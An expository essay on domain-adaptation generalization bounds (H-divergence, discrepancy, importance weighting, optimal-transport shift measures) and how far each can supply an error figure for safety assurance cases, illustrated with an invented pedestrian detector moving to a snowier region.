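# Generalization bounds under covariate and domain shift, and their use in safety assurance

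## Error under shift, and what a safety argument needs to know

A generalization bound is an upper limit on how often a trained model will err on new inputs, calculated from its errors on inputs whose correct answers are already known. The classic bounds, which derive from a 1971 paper by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, assume that old and new inputs come from the same distribution, so that each kind of input is as common in use as it was in the data. Developers of perception software for cars and aircraft can rarely guarantee this, because they collect and label images in certain places and seasons, with certain cameras, and the software is then used in other conditions. Domain adaptation theory, a branch of machine learning theory, addresses this mismatch with bounds that limit the error in the new conditions to the error in the old ones plus some measure of how much the two differ.

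Safety engineers want such a result because they have to argue that a system is acceptably safe before it enters service, when they have the least labelled data from service.

### Domains, errors and the assurance case

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a probability distribution over inputs together with a labelling function, which assigns each input its correct label or, where the label is uncertain, a probability. The source domain is the one from which developers drew their labelled training and test data. The target domain is the one the system meets in operation. A model h has a source error ε_S(h), the probability that it mislabels a random input from the source domain, and a target error ε_T(h), the same probability for the target domain. Developers cannot observe either error directly, because a test yields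 only the empirical error, the fraction of a finite sample that the model mislabels.

If every wrong answer counts as one and every right answer as zero, the error rate is the probability of failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) proves this for classifiers with two labels and uses it to turn an aviation safety target into a requirement on a neural network that detects no-entry signs from a taxiing aircraft. The safety assessment allows the network to miss a sign with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The network examines twelve images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six. If misses in separate images were independent, a miss rate of up to 12.4% per image would meet the target. Pai sets the requirement in testing at 10%.

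Pai concedes that consecutive frames from one camera are not independent. In the extreme case where the network succeeds or fails on all twelve frames together, voting does not help, and a network that just meets the requirement misses one sign in ten. Pai replies that engineers use the independence assumption only to set the requirement, and must verify the component on real, correlated sequences. This is reasonable, but it leaves the harder part of the problem to verification.

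Such a figure ends up in an assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition of this as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". In one of its sample requirements, a car's detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a published safety case for a similar component, a machine-learned part of a pedestrian emergency-braking system. It follows the AMLAS process, which produces 34 items of evidence.

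The "given operating environment" in that definition is the operating domain, the conditions in which designers intend and regulators permit the system to work, which standards call the operational design domain (ODD). EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines it in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) as a set of operating parameters with their range and distribution. The distribution matters here because an ODD that merely lists snow among the permitted conditions fits both a city with two snowy days a year and a city with sixty. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, warn that safety guarantees may fail once a system leaves its ODD. But a system can also stay within the permitted range and still meet a target domain quite unlike its source domain.

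EASA's concept paper defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. EASA asks applicants to demonstrate this with bounds that they check on test data, but doing so does not address shift. That is left to a separate requirement that the data be representative, meaning that their key characteristics must have a distribution similar to that of the intended application. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment in June 2026.

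### Three ways for conditions to change

Let x stand for an input, such as a camera image, and y for its correct label. Covariate shift is a change in p(x), how often each input occurs, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. A pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian in the dark, but the model sees many more dark images than before and may be worse at them. Fog beyond what the designers anticipated and a camera that begins to blur have the same effect.

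Under label shift, by contrast, p(y) changes but p(x|y), how examples of each class look, stays the same. Suppose a landing system classifies the runway ahead as clear or occupied, and misclassifies 1% of clear runways and 5% of occupied ones (the figures are invented). If 5% of the images show an occupied runway, its overall error is 1.2%. At a busier airport where 20% do, the error is 1.8%, even though occupied runways look the same as before.

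The most awkward case is a change in p(y|x) itself, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift, where the right answer for the same input changes. For example, an oncoming car on the driver's left is ordinary traffic in the United States but an emergency in Britain. A million unlabelled images from the new country would show how often such scenes occur, but not that their meaning has changed. To learn that, the developer needs labels or knowledge of the local rules of the road.

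Real changes of region tend to combine these kinds of shift. Hodge and colleagues classify the American car imported to Britain as a case of covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ, but the Ohio scene suggests that it is also a case of concept shift. The distinction still matters because a method that corrects for covariate shift assumes that p(y|x) has not changed. Ben-David and colleagues instead let the labelling rule differ between domains, but for a low error they require that some single rule work well in both.

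### Two bounds that hold without shift

When source and target domains are identical, bounding the error is a solved problem, and the solution fits on a line. Suppose developers fix a model h and then draw n labelled inputs independently from the source domain. Write ε̂_S(h) for the fraction that h gets wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool that Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, develops at length, the probability that the true error exceeds this fraction by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting that expression equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

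ε_S(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.01 the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many images.

The parameter δ is an upper limit on the probability that the test set gives a ceiling below the model's true error, and 1 − δ is the confidence. The true error is fixed, so the randomness comes only from which images are drawn. If a thousand teams each drew a fresh test set for the same model and computed the ceiling with δ = 0.01, we should expect at most about ten to get a ceiling below the true error, and those teams could not tell from their own data. Pai uses a two-sided version of the inequality to size the test set for the sign detector. A margin of 1.2 points at δ = 0.001 requires 26,393 independent samples from a representative distribution.

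*PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) explains that the inequality applies to a classifier when the developers fix the model before drawing the test data. Seldin illustrates the danger of choosing afterwards with a selector who lets each of many archers shoot once and sends the one with the best shot to a competition. That archer may well be a poor one who got lucky. A team that tries a thousand models on one test set and reports the best score has the same problem. The standard correction replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(1000/δ), which for 10,000 images widens the margin from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

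A bound can also be correct but useless. With two test images and δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's margin is 107 percentage points. The resulting bound is called vacuous, because it exceeds 100% and so holds for any model. A ceiling of 27% is not vacuous in this technical sense, but it doesn't help an assurance case that needs 5%.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary when failures are very rare, because its margin shrinks only as 1/√n, however small the error is. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives the example of testers who want to show that a system gives a ridiculous answer less than 0.052% of the time. They would need around ten million samples with Hoeffding's inequality, but fewer than 10,000 with a Chernoff bound, which uses the fact that the rate is near zero.

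Safety engineers often use a still simpler rule for tests that end with no failures at all. If the true failure probability is p or more, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−pn). Requiring that chance to be no more than δ gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p.

For p = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.01 this comes to about 46,000 trials. Supporting the same claim with Hoeffding's inequality would take some 230 million. If even one of the 46,000 trials fails, however, they no longer support the claim. A plan that allows one failure needs roughly 66,000 trials, and the testers have to choose that plan before they start.

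All these counts are of independent samples. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 46,000 frames in under twenty-six minutes, but one drive of that length does not prove that the failure rate is below one in ten thousand. The number of independent samples in a drive depends on how quickly the scene changes, and neither formula gives that number.

### A pedestrian detector moves north

In an invented example that later sections also use, a company trains and tests a pedestrian detector in a mild region and then wants to sell it in a colder, darker one. Every image contains a pedestrian and falls under one of four conditions. Only misses count as errors, not false alarms.

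| Condition | Miss rate | Share of source domain | Share of target domain | Contribution to source error | Contribution to target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 points | 0.30 points |
| Rain | 3% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 points | 0.45 points |
| Night | 5% | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.70 points | 1.75 points |
| Snow | 12% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.12 points | 2.40 points |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.97% | 4.90% |

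The detector and its miss rate under each condition are the same in both regions. Only the mix of conditions changes, so this is covariate shift. The shift is mild, because all four conditions already occur in the source domain, but the error still rises by a factor of two and a half. Snow accounts for about 6% of the misses in the old region and almost half in the new one.

Suppose the company tests on 10,000 independent source images and sees 197 misses. Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.01 then gives an upper bound of 3.5% on the source error. That bound is valid for the source, but the target error is 4.9%. With a million source images and the same miss rate, the bound drops to 2.1%, even further below the target error. The extra testing gives the company a tighter guarantee on the source error, which is not the error rate its new customers will see.

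Calculating the 4.9% is simple arithmetic given every value in the table, but the company doesn't know them all. Its 10,000 test images include about 100 taken in snow, with perhaps a dozen misses among them, so the 12% is a rough estimate. The target shares are a forecast. The calculation also assumes that snow up north looks like the snow in the test set, which no source image can confirm. The test set might show wet flakes at midday, for example, while the northern snow is dry powder under street lamps.

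There are four main answers to whether theory can supply the 4.9%, or a usefully low ceiling on it, before anyone has labelled data from the target domain. One is that divergence bounds, which add a measure of the distance between the domains to the source error, can guide the choice of data and model but will not give a figure for an assurance case. A more hopeful answer is that the figure can come from the labelled source images, each weighted by how much more common such images are in the target domain. A third is to bound the error by measuring how much models disagree on unlabelled images from the operating domain, which cost less than labelled ones. The most conservative is that the figure has to come from labelled tests in the operating domain, and that theory can only determine how many tests are enough.

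## The view that theory guides design but supplies no number

The best-known bound in domain adaptation theory is the sum of three terms: the model's source error, a distance between the two domains, and the joint error λ, which is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can reach. Ben-David and colleagues, who proved it, did not offer it as a way to compute an error rate. They plotted a simplified bound of this kind beside measured errors and used the curves to compare sources of training data and decide how heavily to weight each, but warned that the curves were "not meant to be numerical proxies for the true error".

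### A distance that depends on the model class

The obvious way to compare two domains is the variation distance, which is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any set of inputs. If the labels follow the same rule in both domains, no model's error can rise by more than half this distance. Ben-David and colleagues object that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it is stricter than necessary because it includes differences that no model of the kind in use could turn into errors.

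Their alternative restricts the comparison to a model class H, such as all the detectors that developers could obtain by setting the weights of one network. Each model h with a yes-or-no output picks out a set of inputs, those on which its output is 1. The H-divergence is the variation distance computed over these sets alone:

d_H(S, T) = 2 · max over h in H of | P_S(h(x) = 1) − P_T(h(x) = 1) |.

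The divergence runs from 0 to 2 and depends on the class H as much as on the data. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the divergence between any two domains is zero if H contains only the two constant models, and equals the variation distance if H contains every possible yes-or-no function.

The bound itself needs a slightly different quantity, the HΔH-divergence, which uses the sets of inputs on which two models in H disagree:

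d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P_S(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_T(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) |.

The H-divergence can be smaller than the HΔH-divergence. Suppose every model in H labels an image by whether its brightness exceeds some threshold. All the source images were taken at dusk, and the target images half at noon and half at midnight. One threshold can separate dusk from noon or from midnight, but not from both, so the H-divergence is 1. But two models with thresholds just below and just above the brightness of dusk disagree on every source image and on no target image, so the HΔH-divergence is 2, the maximum.

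*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) first stated the bound, using the H-divergence. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007) corrected this to the HΔH-divergence.

### Deriving the bound

The proof takes three steps. ε_S(h, h′) is the probability that models h and h′ disagree on a random source input, and ε_T(h, h′) is the same probability for a random target input. Let h* be the model in H with the smallest sum of source and target error, λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

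Whenever h mislabels a target input, either h* mislabels it too or the two models disagree. So

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).

This is the triangle inequality for disagreement. The next step moves the disagreement from the target domain to the source. Both h and h* belong to H, so the inputs on which they disagree form one of the sets that the HΔH-divergence compares, and the probability of that set can differ between the domains by at most half the divergence:

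ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T).

Finally, if h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong there, which gives ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Put the three together and the two errors of h* add up to λ:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The bound does not require the assumption of covariate shift, because λ accounts for any change in the labelling rule. If every image showed the oncoming car from the earlier example, any model would be wrong in either Ohio or Britain, so λ would be 1 and the bound would be vacuous, however similar the roads looked.

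Developers can estimate the source error from labelled source images and the divergence from unlabelled images of both domains, but they cannot estimate λ, because it includes the error of h* on target images, for which they have no labels. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model. In their experiments they assume that λ is negligible and leave it out.

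### What finite samples add

So far the divergence is a property of the true distributions. From m unlabelled inputs per domain, developers can compute only an empirical version, and Ben-David and colleagues add a margin for the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4 √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ) + λ.

Here v is the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that models in H can label in every possible way. It measures how rich the class is. The source error must also be estimated, but for a model fixed in advance this adds only Hoeffding's margin from the previous section, which is 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 test images.

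The margin on the divergence is far larger. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews from Amazon, using linear classifiers over 1,600 words and phrases, with a VC dimension of 1,601. They had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per type of product. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.01 the margin works out at 9.7, or 970 percentage points. Bringing it down to ten points would take about 98 million reviews from each domain. And these are small linear models. (A later section takes up the values that researchers have computed for neural networks.)

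### Losses other than right and wrong

A pedestrian detector may also report how far away the pedestrian is, and a mistake of ten centimetres is not the same as one of ten metres. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the theory to such outputs. They replace disagreement with a loss L(y, y′), which measures how far apart two answers are, and define the discrepancy distance as

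disc_L(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of | E_S[L(h(x), h′(x))] − E_T[L(h(x), h′(x))] |,

where E_S and E_T are averages over the source and target domains. When the loss is 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones, this is half the HΔH-divergence. Mansour and colleagues also replace the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class can fit random noise on the sample at hand, which can give smaller margins.

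Their bound on the target error also has a different form. It requires a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, so it covers absolute error but not squared error. Let h_S and h_T be the best models in H for the source and target domains. The target loss of h is at most the sum of the target loss of h_T, the average loss between h and h_S on source inputs, the discrepancy, and the average loss between h_S and h_T on source inputs.

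Mansour and colleagues show the advantage of their bound with a class that contains only one model. If that model is the detector that moves north, with a source error of 1.97% and a target error of 4.90%, the discrepancy is zero because a model cannot disagree with itself. The Ben-David bound includes the source error twice and the target error once, which gives 8.8%. The bound of Mansour and colleagues gives exactly 4.90%, but only because one of its terms is the target error of the best available model, which here is the detector itself. A company would therefore need to know the detector's target error before it could compute the bound.

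Neither bound is always smaller. Mohri's lecture slides, *Domain Adaptation*, give a sharper version that replaces h_S and h_T with whichever two models make the bound smallest, but it still includes a target loss measured against the true target labels. Local discrepancies, which compare only some of the models in the class, can also tighten such bounds, but according to *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023), developers cannot estimate them in the standard setting, where they have no target labels.

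### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Maximising over every model in a class sounds hopeless, but there is a neat shortcut. Mix equal numbers of unlabelled source and target images, label each with the domain it came from, and train a classifier to tell the domains apart. If the best classifier in H does this with error rate e, the empirical H-divergence is

2(1 − 2e).

A classifier that is right every time gives a divergence of 2, and one that does no better than a coin gives 0. (This requires that H contain the reverse of each of its models, so that a classifier that is always wrong counts as always right.)

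Suppose the company with the pedestrian detector runs this test on images from home and from the north. The best strategy is to guess "north" for night and snow and "home" for clear days and rain. This strategy is wrong on 15% of the home images and 45% of the northern ones, an average of 30%, so the divergence is 0.80.

The formula requires the best classifier in the class, and training may not find it. As Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues noted in 2006, even approximating the error of the best linear classifier is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. They trained an ordinary classifier instead and warned that the result is not a valid upper bound on the target error. Suppose the company's classifier learns to recognise snow but not night. Its error is 40.5%, the estimated divergence falls to 0.38, and the company's supposed ceiling drops by 21 points, although neither region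 has changed. If the classifier learns nothing, the estimated divergence is zero and the ceiling is the source error of 2% plus λ. If λ is small, this ceiling is below the true target error.

A classifier drawn from H also estimates only the H-divergence, which Ben-David and colleagues treat as a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence that the theorem needs. A guarantee requires an upper bound, but both shortcuts give a lower one. So a domain classifier's low error on fresh images is good evidence that two domains differ, but high error is weak evidence that they are alike, which is what a safety argument would need to show.

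### The northern detector, and a new camera

Now suppose that the search succeeds and that H is rich enough to separate the four conditions, so that some pair of models disagrees on every night and snow image and on no others. That pair disagrees on 15% of source images and 55% of target images. Half the HΔH-divergence is therefore 0.40, and the bound is

1.97% + 40% + λ ≈ 42% + λ,

against a true target error of 4.9%. More data would not help, because 0.40 is the true value and not an estimate with a margin.

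The bound is loose because it must hold for every model in H. One of these might be a detector that misses every pedestrian at night or in snow and detects all others. Its error would rise from 15% at home to 55% in the north, and with λ at zero the bound would be exact. The error of the company's real detector rises by only 2.9 points, but source error is the only term in the bound that differs between the two detectors.

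In this example, the theory gives a slightly worse bound than the cruder variation distance it replaced. Half the variation distance between the two mixes of conditions is also 0.40, which under covariate shift gives a ceiling of 42% with no λ to add. The HΔH-divergence improves on the variation distance only when the class cannot detect every difference between the two mixes. The company could choose such a class, but a class too crude to distinguish snow from sunshine may contain no good detector, and then λ grows.

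A change of sensor is worse for the bound. Suppose the new cars carry a different camera that leaves a faint, constant pattern of noise in each image. People can't see the pattern and it doesn't affect the detector, but a domain classifier recognises it every time. If the class used in the bound can do so too, the divergence is 2. Half of that, or 100%, enters the bound, which becomes 102% plus λ. The bound would still be 102% plus λ even if the detector made fewer mistakes with the new camera.

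Real data can come close to this. In 2006 Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues adapted a program that tags words with their parts of speech from the *Wall Street Journal* to biomedical abstracts. With the original three million features, a linear classifier separated the two kinds of text so well that the estimated divergence was 1.796 out of 2. Half of that is 90 percentage points, before any other term. The tagger's error on the biomedical text was 25.3%. (The comparison is rough, because the theorem covers two labels and the tagger chooses among many.)

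### What the bound is good for

A bound that is useless as an error rate can still be useful for comparisons. A developer choosing between two training sets needs to know which will give the lower target error, and a bound that is forty percentage points too high for both may be enough for that.

The best evidence for this view comes from experiments on Amazon product reviews. Blitzer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones and tested them on clothing. They used a domain classifier to estimate the distance from clothing to each of four other product types, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kitchen appliances were closest at 0.336, followed by electronics at 0.447, DVDs at 0.715 and books at 0.780. More distant sources led to higher errors on clothing. The distances were therefore useful for comparing sources, but they could not be read as error rates, because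 for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half, the error of a coin toss.

The theory also predicts when developers should leave source data out of training. Suppose they have a few labelled target examples and many labelled source examples, and must decide how much weight to give each group. The simplified bound implies that beyond a certain number of target examples, the source data should get no weight, however much of it there is, because its bias outweighs its benefit. With DVD reviews as the source, Blitzer and colleagues put this threshold at 3,130 target reviews. The exact figure depends on a constant they chose for convenience, but the measured errors followed the predicted pattern, and the weights that minimised the bound also gave low errors.

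The company with the detector can use these terms to plan its work. Before it ships anything, it should train a domain classifier on unlabelled northern images and look at the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the north. These will mostly show snow, which appears in 20% of the northern images and 1% of the company's own, so the company should collect labelled snow images first. Mansour and colleagues support this by proving that if two models in H disagree on exactly some set of inputs, and the source sample contains none of them, then no reweighting of the source sample can bring the empirical discrepancy below that set's share of the target sample. If the company had no snow images at all, the discrepancy could not fall below 0.20. Where the right response to a scene may have changed, as with the oncoming car, the company should suspect a large λ and distrust the transfer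 even if the images look alike.

I find the argument that theory guides design persuasive for choosing data, but the evidence is weaker for choosing models. The 2006 tagging experiment compared three ways of representing words. The theory favours a representation with low training loss on the source domain and low divergence between the source and target domains.

| Representation | Source training loss | Estimated divergence | Target error |
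|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning, a method that links words across the two domains by the words they appear with, has the lowest sum and the lowest error. But the random projection has a much lower sum than the original features and more than twice their error. A developer who ranked the three by their sums would have correctly chosen the best one but put the other two in the wrong order.

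### When matching the domains makes things worse

Developers also trained models to make the bound small. If a network converts each image into internal features, and a domain classifier cannot tell source features from target features, then the divergence computed on those features is low. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), one part is trained to tell the domains apart, while the rest is trained to produce features that prevent this. *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (2026) still uses this idea, justifying its training method as minimising a stand-in for the divergence term.

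λ depends on the features, and training changes them. Zhao and colleagues use an example on the number line to show how serious this problem can be. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½ and 0 above it. A model that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere is correct on every input in both domains, so λ is zero.

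Now suppose the network shifts every source input up by 1 and every target input down by 1. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so every measure of divergence between their features is zero. But the label is now 1 in the upper half of the interval for source inputs and in the lower half for target inputs. Any label a model predicts at a given point is therefore right for one domain and wrong for the other. Its source and target errors always add up to 100%, so a model with no source error gets every target input wrong.

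The theorem still holds, because λ has gone from 0 to 1 and the bound correctly allows a target error of 100%. A developer watching the training would see zero source error and zero divergence, but not the rise in λ, which can't be measured without target labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, calls the bound "not a magic transfer theorem" for this reason.

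Zhao and colleagues prove a second result that needs only a difference in how common the labels are, so it applies even if real networks have no reason to invert the labels as in the previous example. In the landing system example, 5% of runways are occupied at the old airport and 20% at the new one. If the classifier's features have the same distribution at both airports, it must output "occupied" equally often at both. The true rates differ by 15 percentage points, so its error rates at the two airports must add up to at least 15%.

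The theorem of Zhao and colleagues also covers features that match only partly:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features) )²,

provided the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. The Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For the two airports with matched features the formula gives a floor of about 2%, much weaker than the 15% from simple counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their floor isn't always tight. In their own number-line example it is zero, because half the labels are 1 in both domains, while the errors really add up to 100%.

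They then trained DANNs to transfer between three collections of digits, two handwritten and one photographed from house numbers, in which the ten digits occur with different frequencies. In all four tests, target accuracy rose within the first ten rounds of training, then slowly fell while source accuracy kept improving. A growing λ would produce this pattern, but the fall does not prove that label frequencies caused it. They also write that further matching "will only increase the target error" when label frequencies differ. A lower bound cannot show this, because the error may already be well above the bound and need not rise with it. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), nevertheless calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ, and proposes matching the features within each class instead.

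The divergence is a useful warning sign only when developers measure it on features that they did not train to reduce it. After such training, a low value is no longer evidence that the model will transfer.

### Does the 2026 work remove λ?

Several researchers have tried to replace λ because it causes most of the problems. In Zhao and colleagues' bound, the third term is the difference between the source and target labelling rules, averaged over whichever domain gives the smaller value. This term is zero under covariate shift.

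Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, showed that the difference between the two rules at a given input is defined only if both domains contain such inputs. If the source domain has no snow, the source labels don't determine a rule for snow, so one can choose any rule and get any value for the term. Of the nine earlier bounds they compare, published between 2006 and 2025, seven keep λ and the other two have this defect.

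Their remedy is to compare labels at nearby inputs instead of identical ones. Imagine the source images as piles of earth and the target images as holes to be filled. Optimal transport is the plan that moves the earth for the least total cost, where cost is distance travelled. Chen and Xia add a penalty that makes the best plan unique. They define covariate shift as the cost of this plan, and concept shift as the average difference between the label distributions of the source and target inputs that it pairs up. Every input in the plan comes from a domain that contains it, so both quantities always make sense. The bound is then

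target error ≤ source error + A · covariate shift + B · concept shift.

The factor B reflects how fast the loss changes with the true label. The factor A reflects how fast the loss changes with the model's output, multiplied by how fast that output changes with the input. The bound requires these rates to be finite, but a yes-or-no decision jumps from one answer to the other, so the bound applies to a detector's graded score and not directly to its count of misses.

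λ is gone from the formula, and Chen and Xia can estimate everything that remains. To estimate the concept shift, however, they take each pair of source and target examples in the plan and compare their labels. They need labelled data from the target domain. The unknown part of λ was the part that depended on target labels, and the new term depends on them too. I would say that they have replaced λ with something better defined and measurable, but they have not removed the need that made λ a problem.

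The results are useful for diagnosis. In a competition to predict enzyme stability, Chen and Xia trained a model on 60 enzyme families and applied it to 120 others. Their estimated bounds were just above the measured errors, and most of the difference came from concept shift, which helps explain why thousands of entrants had struggled. PACS, a collection of 9,991 images in different visual styles, is the task most like a change of camera. The estimates on PACS were looser but still rose and fell with the measured error. For this task, Chen and Xia computed the bound on the features of a large network, treating only its final layer as the model.

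The estimate supplies a number but not a guarantee. In high dimensions, the standard estimate of transport cost is much too large, which errs on the safe side. Chen and Xia correct it to be accurate on average and prove that the corrected version converges once the samples are large enough, but they don't say how large. An engineer with a particular sample therefore gets a good estimate of an upper bound, but that estimate may be too low.

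They also report that many of the algorithms built to cope with shift do no better than ordinary training on DomainBed, a standard benchmark for models that must work in new domains. This finding counts against using theory for design.

The new bound would be most useful to the company after a disappointing trial in the north, for finding out whether unfamiliar images or changed labels caused the poor result. To get the error rate, the company could instead count the detector's misses on 10,000 independent labelled images from the north and add Hoeffding's margin. This would require neither a transport plan nor a limit on how fast the detector's score can change.

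## The view that reweighted source data give a number

On a more hopeful view, the company can compute its northern error rate by weighting its 10,000 labelled images from home to match the north. The calculation concerns one detector instead of the worst pair in a class, and it contains no λ. In the example, it gives an upper bound on the error rate of 7% to 10%, depending on what the company knows, compared with 42% plus λ from the divergence bound.

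### Why the weights work

The importance weight of an input x is w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x), its probability density in the target domain divided by its density in the source domain. Let ℓ(x, y) be 1 if the detector h is wrong on input x with label y, and 0 if it is right. The average weighted error over the source domain is

E_S[w(x) ℓ(x, y)] = Σ_x p_S(x) · (p_T(x) / p_S(x)) · Σ_y p(y|x) ℓ(x, y)

= Σ_x p_T(x) · Σ_y p(y|x) ℓ(x, y) = ε_T(h).

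The source densities cancel, leaving the target error. For continuous inputs, the sums over x become integrals. Shimodaira (2000) introduced such weights in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* to fit statistical models under covariate shift. The company has the simpler task of measuring the error of a detector it has already trained.

The weights are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 for clear days, 1 for rain, 2.5 for night and 20 for snow. Each condition's contribution to the target error is its contribution to the source error times its weight (for snow, 0.12 × 20 = 2.40 points), and the four contributions add up to 4.90%.

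The derivation uses the covariate shift assumption when it writes the same p(y|x) for both domains. It uses the overlap assumption when it divides by p_S(x), which must be nonzero for every input that occurs in the target domain. If the company had no snow images, the weighted sum would omit the errors on snow and come to only 2.5%.

A simple check can catch this. When overlap holds, the weights average exactly 1 over the source domain, but without snow they would average 0.8, because a fifth of the northern images would have no counterpart at home. The check fails if the company uses normalised weights, a common variant that rescales the weights to a fixed total. It would then report an error of 3.1%, still far too low, with no sign that anything was missing. (A later section asks whether engineers can establish covariate shift and overlap for a real change of region, season or sensor.)

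### The largest weight and the second moment

The identity concerns averages over the whole source domain, and a test set is finite. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how much this matters when the weights are known. Write ε̂_w(h) for the weighted error on n test images, the sum of the weights of the images that h gets wrong, divided by n. Hoeffding's inequality in its basic form needs every term of an average to lie between 0 and 1. Here a single term can be as large as the largest weight M, so the margin grows by that factor:

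ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_w(h) + M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With M = 20, the margin of 1.5 points for 10,000 images becomes 30 points. If the weighted error on the test set equals its expected value of 4.9%, the upper bound is 35%.

This is wasteful, because the formula allows for every image having a weight of 20 when only one in a hundred does. Bernstein's inequality also takes account of σ², the variance of the weighted error of a single random image:

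ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_w(h) + a + √( a² + 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ), where a = M ln(1/δ) / (3n).

The largest weight now appears only in a, which is 0.3 points. The variance is 0.53, and the ceiling drops to 7.4%.

σ² depends on the miss rate under each condition, which the company doesn't know. Estimating it from the same test set would add an error that this formula doesn't cover. Cortes and colleagues replace σ² with upper limits that depend on the weights and the target error. The simplest is the second moment of the weights, E_S[w²]. In the example, each condition contributes its target share squared, divided by its source share, so the second moment is 0.129 + 0.150 + 0.875 + 4.000 = 5.15. Using that for σ² gives a ceiling of 12.1%.

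Bounding the variance using the largest weight, M, gives a tighter result here. The average of w²ℓ is at most M times the average of wℓ, which is the target error ε_T, so σ² ≤ M ε_T − ε_T². The largest ε_T that satisfies Bernstein's inequality with this variance bound is 9.4%.

| What the company uses | Ceiling on the northern error |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, largest weight | 35% |
| Bernstein, second moment | 12.1% |
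| Bernstein, largest weight | 9.4% |
| Bernstein, true variance | 7.4% |
| (True target error) | (4.9%) |

The second moment and the largest weight are two members of one family. The Rényi divergence of order α measures how far the target distribution departs from the source, and its exponential is

d_α = ( Σ_x p_T(x) · w(x)^(α−1) )^(1/(α−1)).

For α = 2, this is the second moment, 5.15. As α grows, it depends more on the largest weights, and in the limit it equals M, which is 20. Cortes and colleagues prove a version of the Bernstein bound for every order from 2 upwards, and developers can choose whichever gives the lowest ceiling.

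They also prove that no analysis can make the second moment irrelevant. Consider a detector that misses every pedestrian. Its weighted error is just the average weight of the test images, which varies by about two points around 100% from one test set to the next, although the detector's true error is exactly 100%. (PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern the average error of a randomly drawn model, have weighted versions too, and so do prediction sets, which list several possible answers. Later sections take these up.)

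### A hundred snow images

Each of the dozen or so misses among the company's 100 snow images adds 0.2 percentage points to the weighted error, while a miss on a clear day adds 0.004. Snow therefore accounts for 91% of the estimate's variance. The number of snow misses typically varies by three or four between test sets, which moves the estimate by about 0.7 points. The detector would have six or fewer snow misses in about one test set in twenty, and the company would then estimate an error of 3.7% or less if the other conditions came out as expected.

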